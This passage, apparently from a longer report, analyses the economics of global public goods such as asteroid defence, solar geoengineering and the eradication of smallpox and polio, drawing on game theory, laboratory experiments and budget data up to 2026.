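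In the weakest-link case, where the smallest contribution determines the result, having countries decide in turn also removes the bad outcome. If the first country pays, the second knows that the third will pay if the first two have, so it pays too. In Varian's two-person version, the only equilibrium that remains is the best of those possible when both decide at once. He notes that Hirshleifer used this as a reason to expect the good outcome in general. That seems optimistic for a large group. One country has to go first, the others must be able to see that its payment is genuine, and it must believe that all 192 of them will follow. In laboratory experiments, groups often fail to reach the best outcome even when they have a leader.

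In Varian's model, contributing in turn can reduce the supply of a summation good. Someone who badly wants the good can move first, contribute nothing, and leave the job to someone who wants it less and so supplies less. Varian therefore advises having the less interested party go first.

Varian also works out which penalties would fix each problem. Under summation, it is enough to fine whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply an amount equal to the harm a failure does to the others. Under weakest-link, he finds that making people liable for failures is not generally enough. A court has to set a level of care for everyone and charge only those who fall short of it. Countries have no such court over them, but Varian points out that the standard also helps people know which of the many equilibria to aim for, even before anyone enforces it. A treaty could serve this purpose for countries.

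### How people play these games

People free ride on public goods much less than the traditional theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer considered one possible explanation, that the theory assumed summation when some goods follow other rules. They tested all three rules, both with players moving in turn and with players choosing simultaneously by sealed bid. The games played in turn strongly supported their predictions, but in the sealed-bid games the players made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. Sealed bids are the better model for governments that can't observe each other's programmes.

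A later experiment suggests how large the differences can be, though it didn't include a weakest-link game. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) recruited 126 students from economics courses and split them between three two-player games: summation with simultaneous choices, summation with players moving in turn, and best-shot with players moving in turn. The players, called Red and Blue, bought investment units at ten cents each, and every unit that counted towards the public good paid something to both. Acting alone, Red would buy 9 units and Blue 8. The efficient total in the summation games was 17. Each student played 14 rounds with changing, anonymous partners.

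In all three games, the selfish prediction is that one player buys everything and the other buys nothing. When players move in turn, Red goes first and buys nothing, Blue buys 8, and they earn $1.14 and $0.35. Over the last five rounds, this is how often the players ended up at the selfish prediction:

| Game | Share of games at the selfish prediction | Average amount of the public good |
|---|---|---|
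| Summation, simultaneous | 1% | 7.16 |
| Summation, in turn | 17% | 6.55 |
| Best-shot, in turn | 61% | 7.33 |

Free riding was far more common under best-shot, as Harrison and Hirshleifer would expect. But the amount supplied was about the same in all three games, and if anything slightly higher under best-shot, where one player usually provided all of it.

Prasnikar and Roth had argued that free riding persists in best-shot games because the less the first player pays, the stronger the second player's incentive to pay. Andreoni and colleagues point out that this was true of all three of their games, so it can't explain the difference between them, and they think fairness explains it. In the summation games, Red can buy a few units and make the result both fairer and better for Blue. In the best-shot game, two players who buy 4 units each get only 4 units' worth of the good, so sharing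 the cost equally wastes half the money. This suggests that countries may be more willing to split the cost of a best-shot programme if they can pay into a common fund, where their money would add up.

In all of these experiments, students played for small sums against one opponent at a time. The results support the claim that the rule affects how people share a burden, but they provide little evidence about whether 193 governments could trust one another.

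### Between the extremes

Very few real efforts follow the formulas exactly. If one country neglects its disease surveillance, the others' surveillance is worth less but still worth something. In his 1985 note, Hirshleifer covered such cases with a weighted sum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and let

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *w*₁ is the weight on the smallest contribution. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary summation. If *w*₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, it is weakest-link. Weights that decline from the smallest contribution to the largest give something in between. With contributions of 1, 2 and 4 and weights of 1, ½ and ¼, for example, *X* is 3. Putting all the weight on the largest contribution gives best-shot.

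Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that the pure forms are uncommon among global problems and that two less strict forms are more relevant. For a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution makes the most difference, but larger ones still help. Their examples include controlling pests and computer viruses. For a better-shot good, the largest contribution makes the most difference, but smaller ones also help. For example, Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and Albert Sabin's later oral one were both useful.

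You might expect a weaker-link good to create roughly the same incentives as a weakest-link good. It may not. Arce and Sandler let two countries contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit, and compare two versions of the benefits:

| Units contributed by the two countries | Benefit to each, version A | Benefit to each, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
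| 2 and 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 |

In version A, both countries contributing 2 units is stable. Each nets 8 − 4 = 4, and a country that alone cut back to 1 unit would also net 4. In version B, that country would net 4.5, so full cooperation isn't stable. The only stable outcomes (leaving randomising aside) have one country contributing a single unit and the other nothing. The contributor nets 1 and the other nets 3, when both could have had 4. The two versions differ by at most one unit of benefit in any row, but that difference turns a problem of trust into one of free riding. Calling a risk "weakest-link" because one careless country could do a lot of damage therefore doesn't show that countries will want to do their part when the others do.

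Arce and Sandler propose a remedy that needs no enforcement. In version B, the two countries set up an institution that picks one of three plans with equal probability: both contribute 2, the first contributes 2 and the second 1, or the reverse. It tells each country only its own part. A country told to contribute 2 doesn't know whether the other is contributing 1 or 2, so it can't do better than comply. On average each country nets 3.67, more than even the free rider gets in the stable outcomes.

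This is clever but fragile. With these numbers, a country told to contribute 2 does just as well by contributing 1 or nothing, so it gains nothing by obeying. If it found out that the other country was also contributing 2, it would cut back. Governments spy on each other, so it might well find out. Arce and Sandler's looser, real-world version is more convincing. Countries can agree in advance that a crisis near Australia will draw peacekeepers mainly from that region and a crisis in Europe mainly from NATO. When they sign, nobody knows which region will have to act first, and afterwards the location of the crisis determines who goes.

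They also find that extra participants can help. When they extend version B to three countries, some stable outcomes have two countries contributing 2 and the third contributing 1, although nothing close to that was stable with two countries. In their better-shot example, all three do best when only two contribute fully, so an agreement that leaves one country out can be better than one that includes everybody. The numbers in these examples were chosen to show what is possible. On best-shot goods, Arce and Sandler report that Hirshleifer expected the gap between voluntary and efficient supply to narrow as the group grows, while in Varian's model with identical members it widens. A larger group is more likely to contain one country that gains enough to provide the good alone, but each country also has more others it can wait for to act.

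### Walls around one's own land

Brooks has a more basic objection, that the island example doesn't work. An owner on Anarchia could build a dike around all of their own land instead of just along the coast, and then a neighbour's low dike couldn't flood them. People can have different amounts of protection, so the smallest contribution no longer sets the level for everyone.

He works this out for a square island split equally between two owners, so that each has two side-lengths of coast. An owner who wants to be safe whatever the neighbour does has to build three side-lengths of dike, two along the coast and one across the middle. If the neighbour then builds along their own coast, the island has five side-lengths of dike, although four would have kept the sea out. In the standard account, cooperation helps by getting everybody to settle on the good equilibrium. Here it also means that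 nobody has to build the wall across the middle.

Brooks finds similar problems with the other usual examples. Wartime convoys across the Atlantic were supposed to be limited by their slowest ship, but they left ships with engine trouble behind, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the way alone because it was fast enough to avoid submarines. In the First World War, armies lost segments of a front without losing all of it. True weakest links are rarer than the textbooks suggest, but they do exist. Brooks is wrong to dismiss the chain bridge on the grounds that nobody built bridges from chains. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of steel bars, and in 1967 one bar broke and the whole bridge fell, killing 46 people.

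How much this matters for existential risks depends on whether a country can protect itself alone. Against an event that would kill everyone everywhere it can't, almost by definition, and the standard analysis still holds. Against a pandemic, an island country that can close its borders may well be able to. In the earlier example, three countries each pay 4 for a protection worth 10. If a country can also protect itself completely for 7, it can be certain of a net gain of 3. Joining the common effort is then better only if it sees at least a 70% chance that both of the others will pay, up from 40% without the private option. The private option makes that country safer, but it makes the shared effort harder to start, because a country that has already protected itself has no reason to contribute.

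## Catastrophes one country could avert: asteroid impact

No country could escape the effects of being on a planet hit by an asteroid ten kilometres across. In *The Big One*, a review of Richard Posner's book about catastrophes, Parson (2007) reports that an asteroid this size hits every 50 to 100 million years and would kill most or all people through fire, shock waves, tsunamis and several years of blocked sunlight.

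Barrett claims in a commentary in Resources that one country would deflect such an asteroid without any help. He supposes that astronomers discover the asteroid 25 years before it hits and that engineers know several ways to change its orbit. He argues that the incentive to act would then be so strong that the only real constraint would be whether the deflection is technically possible.

Barrett is right about the incentives. At $10 million per life, certain extinction would cost the United States $3,400 trillion, about thirty times what the world produces in a year. Several countries might each wait for another to pay, as in the earlier best-shot example, but with stakes this high and 25 years to negotiate, they would probably agree on who should.

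Technical feasibility is a bigger problem than Barrett suggests. NASA has demonstrated only one method, crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid. In September 2022 its DART mission hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, and changed its speed by roughly 2.7 millimetres per second. As a rule of thumb, changing an asteroid's speed by *v* at a time *t* before impact shifts its position by about 3*vt*. (The factor of three is there because a change in speed also changes how long each orbit takes.) With 25 years' warning, the same change in speed would shift an asteroid by about 6,400 kilometres, the radius of the Earth, which is barely enough to turn a direct hit into a miss.

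But a ten-kilometre asteroid is about 300,000 times heavier than Dimorphos, so changing its speed by the same amount would take about 300,000 spacecraft like DART. The most likely alternative is a nuclear explosion near the asteroid, which nobody has tried.

### Somebody has to find it first

Barrett's example also begins after the asteroid has been discovered. Governments have to pay for the search before they know whether there is anything to find, so their incentive is much weaker. An impact that kills eight billion people once every 50 to 100 million years averages 80 to 160 deaths a year, of which three to seven would be American. Removing that risk completely would be worth $34 million to $68 million a year to the United States.

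NASA's programme for finding and tracking asteroids had a budget of $41 million in 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The risk of an extinction-level asteroid alone therefore justifies US spending on roughly the search it already had, but not much more. If all lives are valued equally, the world as a whole would gain over twenty times as much as the United States.

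Smaller asteroids strengthen the case for searching. Parson gives these estimates:

| Diameter | How often one hits | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | More than once a year | An explosion in the upper atmosphere |
| About 50 metres | Every few centuries | A 50-kilometre circle of forest, in Siberia in 1908 |
| About 100 metres | Every few thousand years | An area the size of a large city |
| 1 to 2 kilometres | Every 100,000 to 1 million years | An area the size of France, or very large tsunamis |
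| 10 kilometres | Every 50 to 100 million years | Most or all people |

Parson estimates that asteroids of all sizes cause a total of 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year. Preventing the American share of those deaths would be worth between $0.4 billion and $4 billion a year, so the United States had good reason to pay for a large search by itself.

For a long time it didn't. *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized society for spending far less on asteroids than on preventing plane crashes, although a person's lifetime risk of dying from either was about the same. It also quoted a National Academy of Sciences report's statement that the United States was the only country with an active government search. The United States therefore had no other country's search to free ride on, so the causes of the shortfall were probably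 domestic, as with biosecurity.

Searching has since removed much of the risk that Parson described. Astronomers have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Medium-sized asteroids are harder to find. Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by April 2025 NASA had found only about 45%. Astronomers discovered one asteroid, 2020 LD, only after it had passed closer to the Earth than the Moon is. It was 50 to 200 metres wide and, if it had hit, could have levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

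The search for asteroids is closer to a summation good, or to what Arce and Sandler call a better-shot good, than to a best-shot good. Smaller contributions help even when one country does most of the work, because telescopes in different places see different parts of the sky and astronomers need repeated observations to work out an orbit.

### Medium-sized asteroids

Barrett considers medium-size asteroids a "much bigger risk" than extinction-level ones "because they're more common", as he told the Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015). They are certainly more likely to hit in anyone's lifetime, but Parson attributes almost all the expected deaths to the largest and rarest impacts. Parson wrote before astronomers had found nearly all the large asteroids, so Barrett's claim is more plausible now than it would have been in 2007.

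If he is right, his argument about incentives applies to a smaller part of the problem. Suppose a 100-metre asteroid is heading for a city of five million people and deflecting it would cost $1 billion. With a few years' warning the people could leave, but the country would still lose a city worth far more than $1 billion. It would gain by paying for the deflection, but it may have no rockets. A country on another continent may have the rockets but would lose only some trade and perhaps an ally if it did nothing.

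Anomaly, summarising Barrett, says a single-best-effort good needs one nation with the ability and, to a lesser extent, the incentive to supply it. The country threatened by a medium-sized asteroid may have the incentive to stop it, while another country has the ability. A rich target could pay that country's space agency to act, but a poor one would depend on charity.

Countries should find it easier to agree on who pays before anyone knows where the next asteroid will land. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so even a very large country is unlikely to be hit by any particular medium-sized asteroid, but every country has some reason to want insurance. Once astronomers work out the impact point, most countries know they are safe. The peacekeeping agreements that Arce and Sandler describe work for the same reason.

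### Who has paid

These are the main missions so far:

| Mission | Agency | Approximate cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | NASA | $325 million | Hit Dimorphos in 2022 and shortened its orbit around its companion by about 33 minutes |
| Hera | European Space Agency (ESA) | €360 million | Launched in October 2024 to inspect Dimorphos, with arrival planned for late 2026 |
| NEO Surveyor | NASA | $1.6 billion | Under construction, with launch due by June 2028 |

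Much as Olson would predict, the largest beneficiary pays most of the bill. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes the United States as leading the effort, with contributions from ESA and Japan and a DART-like mission planned by China. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, should find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids above 140 metres within five years. In a July 2026 review of NASA's major projects, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists no international partners for NEO Surveyor, but lists European and Japanese partners for the Roman telescope, which is for astronomy.

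DART is good evidence that one country will go ahead without its partners. The original plan included a European spacecraft to watch the collision, but European ministers declined to fund it in 2016. NASA went ahead with only a small Italian satellite to take pictures, and ESA approved its Hera mission in 2019. Protecting the Earth was only part of the motive. According to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, the laboratory that built DART had no other planetary missions coming up, and DART filled that gap. DART also roughly tripled the planetary defence budget.

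If the world relies on one country to prevent asteroid impacts, its protection depends on that country's politics. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, or about 90 cents per American, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Kiraly (2026) reports in *You just saved NASA's budget* that Congress gave the telescope $300 million and kept a mission to the asteroid Apophis that the White House had wanted to cancel.

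For 2027 the White House proposed a 26% cut to the NASA division that funds planetary defence, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The telescope has kept its support in Congress, where an appropriations committee proposed $283.7 million for it, AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists, reported in May. But in *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), The Planetary Society said it expected the final decision to slip into the next Congress.

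NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. GAO found that the project was within its cost and schedule limits but had low reserves and problems in testing. Those limits reflect an earlier funding shortage, which delayed the launch by two years and raised the cost above the previous figure of $1 billion. In its 2026 request, NASA planned to cut planetary defence to $81 million by 2028, when most of the spending on the telescope will be over. The NASA Office of Inspector General found only one full-time civil servant overseeing the planetary defence office in May 2025.

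### Who decides

In 2013, the United Nations endorsed two groups to prepare for an asteroid impact. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, pools observations and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to discuss possible missions, but neither group can order anyone to launch one.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning network but barely tested the planning group. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) notes that a small chance of impact isn't unusual for a newly discovered asteroid, because astronomers don't yet have enough data to determine its orbit precisely. In January 2025 the chance passed 1%, and the warning network notified the United Nations.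 The chance peaked at about 3% in February, then fell to almost nothing within days as more observations came in. The planning group had discussed the asteroid, but no government had to decide whether to deflect it.

That decision could have been difficult. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city. It would soon have become too faint to observe until 2028, so governments would have had to start building a spacecraft in response to a 3% risk of impact or wait until 2028, when only four years would be left. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. India was the only country along that line that had itself launched a spacecraft to another planet. The United States and Europe, which had paid for most of the preparations, weren't on the line.

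### Moving the impact point

A failed deflection can also harm people whom the asteroid would otherwise have missed. Before astronomers know exactly where an asteroid will hit, the possible impact points form a narrow band across the Earth. Speeding the asteroid up or slowing it down moves the impact point along this band and, if the push is strong enough, off the Earth. If the push is too weak, the asteroid hits a different place. By the rule of thumb above, a push like DART's ten years before impact moves an asteroid only about 2,600 kilometres, less than half the Earth's radius.

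Whoever deflects an asteroid also chooses the direction, and so decides which countries bear the risk if the deflection fails. Those countries may have been safe before, so they would reasonably want a say in the decision and a promise of compensation. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object is liable for the damage it does on the ground, but it is unclear whether this covers an asteroid that the object has pushed. A government that could help might prefer to do nothing and avoid the blame.

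This objection is much weaker for an extinction-level asteroid, because moving the impact point from one continent to another makes little difference if everyone dies either way. But even then countries would have to coordinate. The best-shot formula assumes that the smaller efforts are harmless, but if one country speeds the asteroid up while another slows it down, their efforts partly cancel out.

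Governments would also disagree about using nuclear explosives. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons there. A government facing extinction would presumably ignore both treaties. But it would want to test the method long before any such emergency, when other governments would have good reason to object.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push harmless ones towards it. An asteroid seems a poor weapon today, because the attacker would need one that was already going to pass close by and would have to wait years, while other countries could track it and try to push it back. The danger would grow with the much more powerful systems needed to deflect an extinction-level asteroid.

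### When one country does too much

All countries want an asteroid to miss the Earth, but they can disagree about how warm the planet should be. Solar geoengineering cools the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first fifteen years, which dozens of countries could afford.

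The economist Martin Weitzman called the result a "free-driver" problem. Unlike a free rider, a free driver finds the good so cheap that it supplies as much as it wants. Countries that want less cooling can't take any of it away, so the country that wants the most sets the level for the whole world.

Suppose five countries want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2 degrees of cooling. Each suffers one unit of harm for every degree too little and two units for every degree too much.

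| How the level is set | Cooling | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 0 degrees | 3.2 |
| Two-thirds majority | 0.2 degrees | 2.8 |
| Simple majority | 0.4 degrees | 3.0 |
| The keenest country decides | 2 degrees | 13.6 |

Letting the country that wants the most cooling decide does over four times as much harm as having no geoengineering. More cooling helps the countries that want more and harms those that already have enough. If too much is twice as harmful as too little, an increase is worthwhile only while the countries that want it outnumber the rest by at least two to one. Weitzman therefore proposed that countries vote on the level and require a supermajority, whose size depends on how much worse too much is than too little. In his model, this gives the best result for the countries as a group.

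The proposal is weak because the country that wants 2 degrees has no reason to accept the vote. The other countries would have to make it stop.

Other countries may have more power to counter solar geoengineering than the model allows. It takes years of flights from known airfields, so they could impose sanctions or attack the aircraft. They could also release gases that warm the planet, though the two sides might end up in an expensive contest over the temperature. A small country probably couldn't continue for long against the wishes of the great powers, so the most likely free driver is a great power or a country under the protection of one. Stopping the flights suddenly would be dangerous, because the warming they had been offsetting would return within a decade or two, so even countries that had opposed the programme from the start might want it to continue.

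## Efforts that fail if one country fails: disease eradication

One country can deflect an asteroid for everyone, but no country can eradicate a disease alone. A country eliminates a disease when it stops the disease from spreading within its borders, and the disease is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it. This makes eradication the clearest real example of a weakest-link good. Neither smallpox nor polio, the two main cases, could have wiped out humanity, so they are evidence about cooperation but not about the size of any existential risk.

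A country can eliminate a disease without vaccinating everybody. Suppose each infected person would infect *R*₀ others if nobody were immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, that person infects only (1 − *p*)*R*₀ others, and the disease dies out once this number falls below one. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, therefore gives the critical level of vaccination as

*p*꜀ = 1 − 1/*R*₀.

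For polio *R*₀ is about 6, so a country has to immunise about 83% of its people. For measles it can be more than twice as large, which pushes the critical level above 90%. If the disease circulates permanently in *N* countries, the world eradicates it only if

min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ) ≥ *p*꜀.

A country that vaccinates 95% of its people can't make up for another that stops at 70%.

### How the world got rid of smallpox

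The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958, and member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed the following year. The disease then circulated continuously in 59 countries with about 60% of the world's people, according to the Center for Global Development's *Millions Saved*. The first plan left national governments to find most of the money and staff. About thirty countries eliminated smallpox over the next seven years, but it persisted in South Asia, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa.

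WHO started an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. Each country had to vaccinate widely, find outbreaks, isolate the patients and vaccinate everyone they had met. Donors sent vaccine and kits for collecting samples, and a new forked needle made vaccination easier. Smallpox was an unusually easy target. Every patient had a distinctive rash, so health workers could find cases without a laboratory. One dose of vaccine protected a person for at least five years, and the disease spread slowly enough for health workers to surround an outbreak with immune people.

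The smallpox campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or $298 million in all. The Center for Global Development reports that the endemic countries paid $200 million of this and international donors $98 million. By a widely used estimate, eradication saves the world $1.42 billion a year, about three-quarters of which goes to developing countries. India gained mostly because its people stopped catching smallpox, and the United States because it could stop vaccinating against it. At a discount rate of 3%, saving that much every year forever is worth about $47 billion, or 159 times what the campaign cost. Barrett (2003) put the ratio of benefits to costs at about 90 to 1, while *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts it above 400 to 1. The higher figure probably counts only the donors' $98 million as the cost.

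By October 1977 the eradication of smallpox depended on Somalia. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the town of Merca, caught the disease from two patients he was showing the way to an isolation camp. Health workers isolated him, traced his contacts and vaccinated more than 50,000 people in the area. If they had missed one infected contact, smallpox could have spread again and other countries would have had to keep guarding against it. Barrett argues in Resources that without the health workers' response, smallpox would still be with us. Nobody caught smallpox from Maalin. After two more years of searching, WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

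Barrett also doubts that the world could do this today. In 1977, Somalia had a government that could help with the search, but that government fell in 1991.

Maalin's was the last natural case, but in 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially hold the virus, so the world's protection depends on how carefully they store it.

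### Polio, with two countries left

In 1988, when polio was endemic in 125 countries and paralysed about a thousand children a day, WHO's members decided to eradicate it. According to *Challenges to global measles eradication*, they expected eradication to take twelve years. Two of the three wild strains have since been eradicated, but the third remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Afghan figures below, and Pakistan's for earlier years, come from ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). Pakistan's latest count comes from IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026).

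| Cases of wild polio | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 25 | 21 | 42 (to 25 October) |
| Pakistan | 74 | 31 | 11 (to 1 December) |

Nine of Pakistan's eleven polio cases were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border. Afghanistan's six most recent cases were in Kandahar, Nangarhar and Kabul, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026).

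These counts understate how far the virus has spread, because polio paralyses only about one in two hundred of the people it infects. In August, when Pakistan had reported only three cases, laboratories had found the virus in 118 of its sewage samples that year and in 58 of Afghanistan's (Khaama Press, *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19*, 2026). The sewage totals also depend on how many samples each country tests, but they make it hard to believe that Pakistan was close to eradicating polio.

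In autumn 2024 the Taliban stopped vaccinators from going house to house and told families to bring their children to mosques and other fixed sites. A former UNICEF officer told VOA that some families can't get to the mosques, and he also blamed malnutrition and a shortage of women vaccinators. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials instead blame refugees returning from Pakistan. Both explanations may be partly right, since returning families can bring the virus but it spreads only among children vaccinators have missed. The ban can't explain the whole rise in cases, which had already gone from two in 2022 to six in 2023, and it came too late in 2024 to explain most of that year's increase.

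Pakistan's government wants the polio campaign to succeed, but armed groups attack the people who carry it out. In the first four days of November 2026, gunmen kidnapped five polio workers and killed two police officers who were on their way to guard a team. More than 200 workers and police officers have died in such attacks since the 1990s, according to The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025*. The militants falsely claim that the vaccine is a Western plot to sterilise Muslim children. The CIA made distrust of vaccination worse by running a fake hepatitis vaccination programme while looking for Osama bin Laden.

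The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which occasionally regains the ability to paralyse and can then start an outbreak. Somalia and Sudan have both had such cases this year. Countries will eventually have to stop using the oral vaccine at about the same time, because any country that continues could reinfect the others.

### Countries that can't and countries that won't

India would have gained from eliminating smallpox on its own. By one estimate, the disease cost it $150 million a year and its campaign cost $17 million. India started a national programme a month after the 1959 vote, but the programme failed because the health service wasn't organised well enough to run it. India was unable to contribute, but outside staff, money and better methods could fix that.

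In 2003, leaders of Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, halted polio vaccination, claiming that the vaccine contained HIV and drugs that cause infertility. The virus spread to at least nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run extra campaigns in areas with more than 300 million people. More money for vaccine would not have helped, because Kano's leaders were unwilling to use it. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004 after officials agreed to use vaccine from Indonesia, another country with a large Muslim population.

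Nigeria's national government had supported vaccination throughout. Counting countries therefore understates how many parties have to cooperate, because a state government or a militia can also be the weakest link. Afghanistan doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its government announced a campaign in November 2026 to vaccinate 12.8 million children, but didn't say whether vaccinators could visit homes.

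When a country lacks the money or staff to eradicate a disease, richer countries can gain by supplying them. Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, so the country could have paid for the entire world's campaign and recovered the money in two years. This easily meets Barrett's condition *B*₁ > *C*. Barrett concludes that, in theory, free riding should not have threatened eradication or the aid to countries that couldn't manage it alone.

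The prospect of a large gain did not guarantee that a country would pay for eradication. The budget for the intensified smallpox campaign passed by two votes. Barrett quotes D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, as saying that all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during its first seven years. Much of the outside help was in kind, such as vaccine from the Soviet Union. *Smallpox and Global Governance*, drawing on Barrett's work, blames free riding among the donors. Doubt that the campaign could work probably mattered too, since WHO had just spent a decade trying to eradicate malaria, at a cost of more than $2 billion, and was failing.

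Polio eradication has attracted far more money than smallpox eradication did. Rotary International, a service organisation, has alone given more than $3 billion, including over $500 million for Pakistan, according to UA.News' *Pakistan records seven wild poliovirus cases since start of 2026* (2026). Rotary's total is more than the whole smallpox campaign cost, even allowing for inflation. Polio funding was still often late or short. *Transitioning Lessons Learned and Assets of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* attributes cancelled vaccination campaigns in vulnerable countries, and the outbreaks that followed, to chronic funding gaps.

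### When the last country has too little to gain

If every country would eliminate a disease once the others had, they face only a coordination problem. Pakistan and Afghanistan, for example, can coordinate by vaccinating against polio at the same time, as they did in November 2026, so that families who cross the border don't carry the virus back into an area that has just finished vaccinating. Pakistan's campaign alone involved more than 200,000 health workers and aimed to reach 24 million children, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026).

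Barrett's model shows how eradication can fail even without conflict or distrust. While the disease is still circulating everywhere, more vaccination abroad means fewer imported infections, so each country has less reason to vaccinate at home. Countries can get stuck controlling the disease without any of them eliminating it. The last country to act has the weakest motive, because the others' success has already made it safer and most of the benefit of eliminating its remaining cases would go to the other countries.

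Suppose the last country with the disease spends $2 million a year on controlling it and could eliminate it for $50 million. At 3% interest, saving $2 million a year forever is worth about $67 million, so the country gains by eliminating the disease. If remote villages raise the cost to $100 million, the country loses about $33 million by eliminating it, even though other countries might save $100 million a year once they could stop vaccinating. Those countries could make elimination worthwhile by paying it more than $33 million. If they won't pay, they would have to threaten it with a penalty larger than its loss.

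Eradication can also compete with more urgent health problems. In 2006, *Science* published several papers that questioned polio eradication, including one that recommended abandoning the global programme. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* reports the critics' argument that poor countries had to put so much effort into using the donors' money that their other health programmes suffered. A health minister who sees a few dozen polio cases a year and thousands of deaths from measles may reasonably want to spend the effort elsewhere. The critics proposed making polio vaccination part of general immunisation once cases fell to 500 a year. This would have helped such a minister, but every country would have had to keep vaccinating as long as the virus circulated anywhere.

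### Weakest-link games in the laboratory

In theory, identical players in a weakest-link game should have no trouble reaching the best outcome. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). They put 107 students into groups of 14 to 16 for ten rounds. In each round every student chose a level of effort from 1 to 7, without talking to the others, and earned this many cents:

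60 + 20 × (smallest number in the group) − 10 × (own number).

Each student earns 130 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. A student who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns 10 cents.

In the first round nearly a third of the students chose 7 and only two chose 1. But after each round they saw the smallest number chosen in their group, and those who had chosen a higher number tended to lower their choice. From the fourth round on, the smallest number was 1 in every group. By the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1.

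Group size helps explain this, because people in larger groups need more trust in each member, as in the earlier example with countries. A student who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. If those are the only possibilities, the student needs to be 50% confident that a single partner will choose 7, but about 95% confident in each of 15 others who decide independently. When Van Huyck and colleagues had students play repeatedly with the same partner, most pairs settled on 7.

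Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, describe their own experiments with the same payoffs, in which average choices fell below 2. They attribute the collapse to players' mistakes. If each of seven other players has a 10% chance of choosing 1 by accident, the chance that none of them does is only 48%, so even a perfectly rational player should choose 1.

Groups do better if effort costs less, if they get advice from people who have played before, or if they can exclude players who contribute too little. Blume and Ortmann (2007) let players make non-binding announcements of what they meant to choose, and many more groups reached the best outcome. Weber (2006) started with pairs and slowly added players until there were twelve, letting newcomers see how the group had done so far. Some of these groups kept their effort high, while effort collapsed in groups that started with twelve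 players. The polio campaign grew in a similar way, since the Americas stopped the virus in 1991, long before most of Africa and Asia did.

Talk helps less if countries can't report their costs precisely. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) study players who each know only their own costs. Most players hold back because somebody else may have high costs, so the group ends up with less than even its least willing member would like. If the players can reveal their exact costs, they have no reason to lie, and all of them gain. But if they can only report whether their costs are likely to be high or low, they can't all be honest in equilibrium, presumably because each wants to encourage the others to do more.

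Cooperation was harder in the laboratory game than in smallpox eradication, because a student who chose a higher number than everyone else gained nothing, while a country that vaccinates protects its own people even if eradication fails. That is probably why some thirty countries eliminated smallpox before the intensified campaign began. The game was easier in another way, because every student was able to choose 7.

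### Treaties that pay the least willing

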